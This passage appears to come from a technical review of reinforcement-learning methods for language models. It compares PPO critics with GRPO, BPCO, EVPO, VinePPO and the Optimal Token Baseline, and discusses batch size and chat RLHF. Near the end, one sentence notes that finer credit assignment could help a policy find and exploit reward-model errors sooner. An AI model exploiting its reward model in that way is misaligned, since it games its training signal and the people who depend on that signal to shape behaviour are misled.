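- Limit the absolute change in a token's probability, not the ratio that PPO clips.
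- Keep the critic's predictions within the range of possible rewards. An ordinary value head can predict 3 when the reward is always 0 or 1, so BPCO passes its output through an arctangent curve that stays within the range.
- Train the critic on the final reward, as VAPO does.
- Do not rescale advantages over the batch. As the policy masters its training problems, advantages should shrink towards zero, and dividing by their standard deviation blows the remaining noise back up.
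- Use a length-dependent λ for the policy, with α around 0.4. The final reward then keeps a weight of about 8% at the first token.

In the experiments, explained variance also approached 1 while training remained unstable when the critic's targets included its own predictions. Explained variance is informative only when it is computed against the rewards actually received.

Changing only the clipping rule stopped the collapse at λ = 1, so the critic was not the only cause. *Unlocking the Critic* goes further and attributes the instability to the policy updates. Its early runs used 2 to 16 updates per batch and failed, while runs with one update on the full batch trained stably for hundreds of steps. The policy updates can't be the whole explanation, because Qi and colleagues still saw instability at λ = 0.99 until they bounded the critic's predictions.

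They then compared BPCO, which used one response per prompt, with Dr. GRPO, which used 16. Both methods used the same total number of responses and the same clipping rule. BPCO did better with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. It also did better with one of two 30-billion-parameter models, and about as well as Dr. GRPO with the other. A third test used open-ended prompts, with a language model scoring each response against a rubric. BPCO learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually reached a comparable reward. Matching the number of responses favours BPCO, because it leaves out the resources needed to train the critic.

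Since the critic is used only in training, it can also receive information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer. This information sped up learning on the large mathematics dataset but led to earlier overfitting on the small one, and it brought no benefit with rubrics.

### Using the critic only when it helps

*EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses either a critic or a group average as the baseline, depending on how well the critic predicts rewards during training. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses and computes the critic's explained variance. If the explained variance is above zero, EVPO uses the critic's predictions as the baseline. Otherwise, it uses the group's mean reward.

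The threshold follows from comparing what each baseline leaves behind. Let P be the variance of the critic's errors, S the variance of the true expected reward across partial responses, and R the variance that comes from chance in the rest of the response. The advantage has a variance of R + P with the critic and R + S with a constant. Substituting these into the definition gives

EV = (S − P) / (S + R)

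which is positive exactly when the critic leaves less variance. This assumes that the critic's errors are unrelated to the chance in the rest of the response. An estimate from one small group will sometimes have the wrong sign, and choosing the baseline with the same rewards that it is subtracted from introduces some bias.

The table shows the best success rate during training on two grid puzzles, a simulated online shop and competition mathematics:

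| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| DAPO | 16.2% | 20.7% | 12.7% | 38.5% |
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

The critic made a large difference in the three tasks where the policy acts over several turns. In one of them, FrozenLake, moves have random outcomes, which is one of the conditions in which Li and colleagues expected critics to help. In mathematics, PPO and GRPO were about equal, and EVPO's 3-point lead over DAPO could be due to chance, since each test used only 32 problems and the table reports each method's score at its best point. EVPO keeps the critic in memory even when not using it.

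### How the answer depends on batch size

Most comparisons of PPO and GRPO use a single batch size. Wei and colleagues varied it across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. All runs in a setting used the same policy objective, so the methods differed in how they computed advantages.

Their explanation concerns the direction of the update. Alignment, c, is the cosine of the angle between an estimator's average gradient and the true one. It is 1 if the estimator points the right way on average. With a noise scale of ν and a batch of B responses, the expected cosine for a single update is approximately

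c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces the noise but cannot raise the cosine above c. Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic typically lowers both ν and c, so it helps in small batches and sets a lower ceiling in large ones. Suppose GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 1,000, and PPO has 0.8 and 200:

| Responses per batch | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 256 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
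| 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

With these invented values, the curves cross at about 1,200 responses. If longer responses raised both noise scales tenfold, the curves would cross at about 12,000 responses.

Wei and colleagues tested the formula on the control tasks, where they could compute a nearly exact gradient from about two million episodes. It predicted the measured cosines with a typical error of 0.003 for the cheetah and 0.015 for the pendulum. For the cheetah, PPO always had the lower alignment, and it had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons.

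For language models they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model as a terminal agent, which completes tasks by running commands over as many as 64 turns. PPO used the length-dependent λ with different values of α, where a larger α means less reliance on the critic. The table gives average accuracy or reward on test benchmarks:

| Task | Responses per batch | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
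|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| Terminal agent | 128 | 29.1% | – | 33.8% | 32.0% |
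| Terminal agent | 512 | 32.9% | – | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Terminal agent | 2,048 | 38.9% | – | 39.1% | 38.5% |

In mathematics, PPO led most clearly with 4 and 16 responses per batch, far fewer than most training runs use. At 1,024 responses and above, GRPO matched the PPO versions that relied lightly on the critic and beat the one that relied on it heavily. For terminal agents, PPO led by as much as 5.9 points at 128 and 512 responses, both ordinary batch sizes, and all three methods tied at 2,048. VAPO, with an α of 0.05, relies on the critic even more heavily than the PPO version that fell behind in mathematics, so its lead over DAPO might disappear with a larger batch.

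The control tasks followed the same pattern. On the pendulum, GRPO began to outperform PPO with α = 0.1 at a batch size of 4 for episodes of 5 actions, 256 for 25 actions and 65,536 for 200 actions. Across these tasks, PPO scored almost the same with λ = 1 as with α = 1.5. The critic was therefore useful mainly as a baseline for each state, and bootstrapping from it added little.

Wei and colleagues found that a terminal agent trained with PPO on batches of 128 matched one trained with GRPO on batches of 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Including the roughly 50 hours spent pretraining the critic brings PPO's total to about 141 hours, still less than half of GRPO's. But every agent run took 200 steps, so GRPO's larger batches necessarily used about four times as much compute. They did not test whether GRPO could match PPO with small batches and more steps. At 2,048 responses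 per batch, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less compute.

The evidence has other limits. Wei and colleagues used only verifiable rewards and one starting model for each language task. They trained the terminal agents once per setting, so the agents' error bars omit variation between runs. Their critics also received privileged information: the reference answer and a solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state for agents. Removing this information in mathematics changed the benchmark averages by at most 0.3 points, but they did not repeat this check for agents, where PPO's advantage was largest.

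### VinePPO: extra samples from intermediate points

A language model can resume writing from any point in a text, so it can estimate the value of a partial response by completing it several times. VinePPO does this at the start of each reasoning step. The policy writes nine continuations from that point, and their average reward replaces the critic's prediction. If three of nine continuations succeed from the start of a step and six of nine succeed from its end, every token in that step gets an advantage of 6/9 − 3/9, or 0.33. The policy doesn't train on the continuations.

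These estimates are unbiased but noisy. At a true success rate of 50%, the average of nine continuations has a standard error of 0.17, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.24. A single estimate can therefore identify a decisive step but not a slightly helpful one. In tests, accuracy improved when the number of continuations rose from one to three, and again from three to nine.

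Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, and VinePPO had higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO. With the larger model, a VinePPO step took up to twice as long as a PPO step, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time. With the smaller model, a step took up to five times as long, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time. The comparison with GRPO and RLOO is less fair because, although every method trained on the same number of responses, VinePPO also generated the continuations. GRPO could have used that compute for larger groups or more prompts.

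The method requires a lot of computation when the reasoning is long. A response with 20 steps needs 180 continuations, and if each covers half the response on average, together they contain as much text as 90 full responses. For an agent that changes files on a computer, the method would also need a saved copy of the computer's state at every point where continuations start.

### The Optimal Token Baseline

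*The Optimal Token Baseline* reduces the noise in long responses without a critic or extra samples. The lowest-variance baseline for whole responses weights each reward by the squared length of the response's gradient. This method applies a similar rule at every position t, using only the gradients up to that point:

Bₜ = ( Σᵢ rᵢ Wᵢₜ ) / ( Σᵢ Wᵢₜ )

Here Wᵢₜ is the sum of the squared gradient lengths of the first t tokens of response i. Suppose one response in a group of two receives a reward of 1 and the other receives 0. If their sums after 50 tokens are 2 and 6 respectively, the baseline at that point is 0.25. If both sums are 20 after 400 tokens, the baseline is 0.5, so the successful response's advantage falls from 0.75 at token 50 to 0.5 at token 400.

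Computing a separate gradient for every token would be far too slow. The method instead uses the squared gradient with respect to the model's raw output scores, which follows from the token probabilities:

w = 1 − 2π(yₜ|sₜ) + Σᵥ π(v|sₜ)²

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A token that the policy was almost certain to choose contributes nearly nothing, and one side of an even two-way choice contributes 0.5. This quantity is proportional to the true squared gradient in the network's last layer, and the paper assumes that the same holds for the other layers.

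Unlike VinePPO, the method has no information about which steps were good. All responses in a group share the same baseline at a given position, so if two responses are equally successful, a good step at token 300 of one gets the same advantage as a mistake at token 300 of the other. The method therefore reduces noise but doesn't improve credit assignment. It also introduces a small bias, because each response's own reward and weights enter the baseline. When the weights are unequal, this bias can change the gradient's direction as well as its size.

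On mathematics problems, training with groups of four performed about as well as training with groups of 32 and used 66% fewer tokens. When the policy could also run Python code, the reduction was 68%. With groups of 16, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 61.5% on four benchmarks, compared with 57.0% for GRPO and 54.6% for RLOO. With Python, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 58.4%, compared with 45.6% for GRPO. Much of the gap arose because training with the older baselines collapsed partway. SimpleTIR, which instead filters out invalid responses, averaged 54.5% in the Python test, so filtering can also prevent much of the harm from these collapses.

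### Short chat responses

Most of these results come from long responses with pass-or-fail rewards, but RLHF for chat often involves much shorter text. In the Llama experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues, RLOO's answers averaged about 60 tokens. The noise bound for 60 tokens is 1% of the bound for 6,000, so the main argument for a critic is much weaker. Reward-model scores also seldom tie, so GRPO and RLOO waste few groups. Both differences suggest that group methods would match PPO at smaller batch sizes than in mathematics, though chat prompts vary more, which could require larger batches.

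The advice on training critics should carry over to chat better. With λ = 0.95, the final score has a direct weight of only 5% in the first token's advantage even in a 60-token answer. Pretraining the critic and using λ = 1 for its targets would therefore help in chat too, particularly if the critic starts as a copy of the reward model. A poorly trained critic may also explain some of PPO's losses in the 2024 comparisons. Other recommendations need adapting. Reward model scores have no fixed range, so someone would have to choose one for BPCO's bounded predictions, and an ordinary chat request has no reference answer to show the critic.

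EVPO's test of explained variance works with any numerical reward, but Pan, Liu and colleagues did not try it with a learned reward model. VinePPO's continuations would take little compute for short answers. But they would value each sentence using the reward model's scores, including its errors, so finer credit could help the policy find and exploit those errors sooner.

A long conversation that receives a single satisfaction score at the end resembles the terminal-agent tasks more than it resembles a one-paragraph reply. A critic may therefore be worth using there, even though the reward comes from human preferences.
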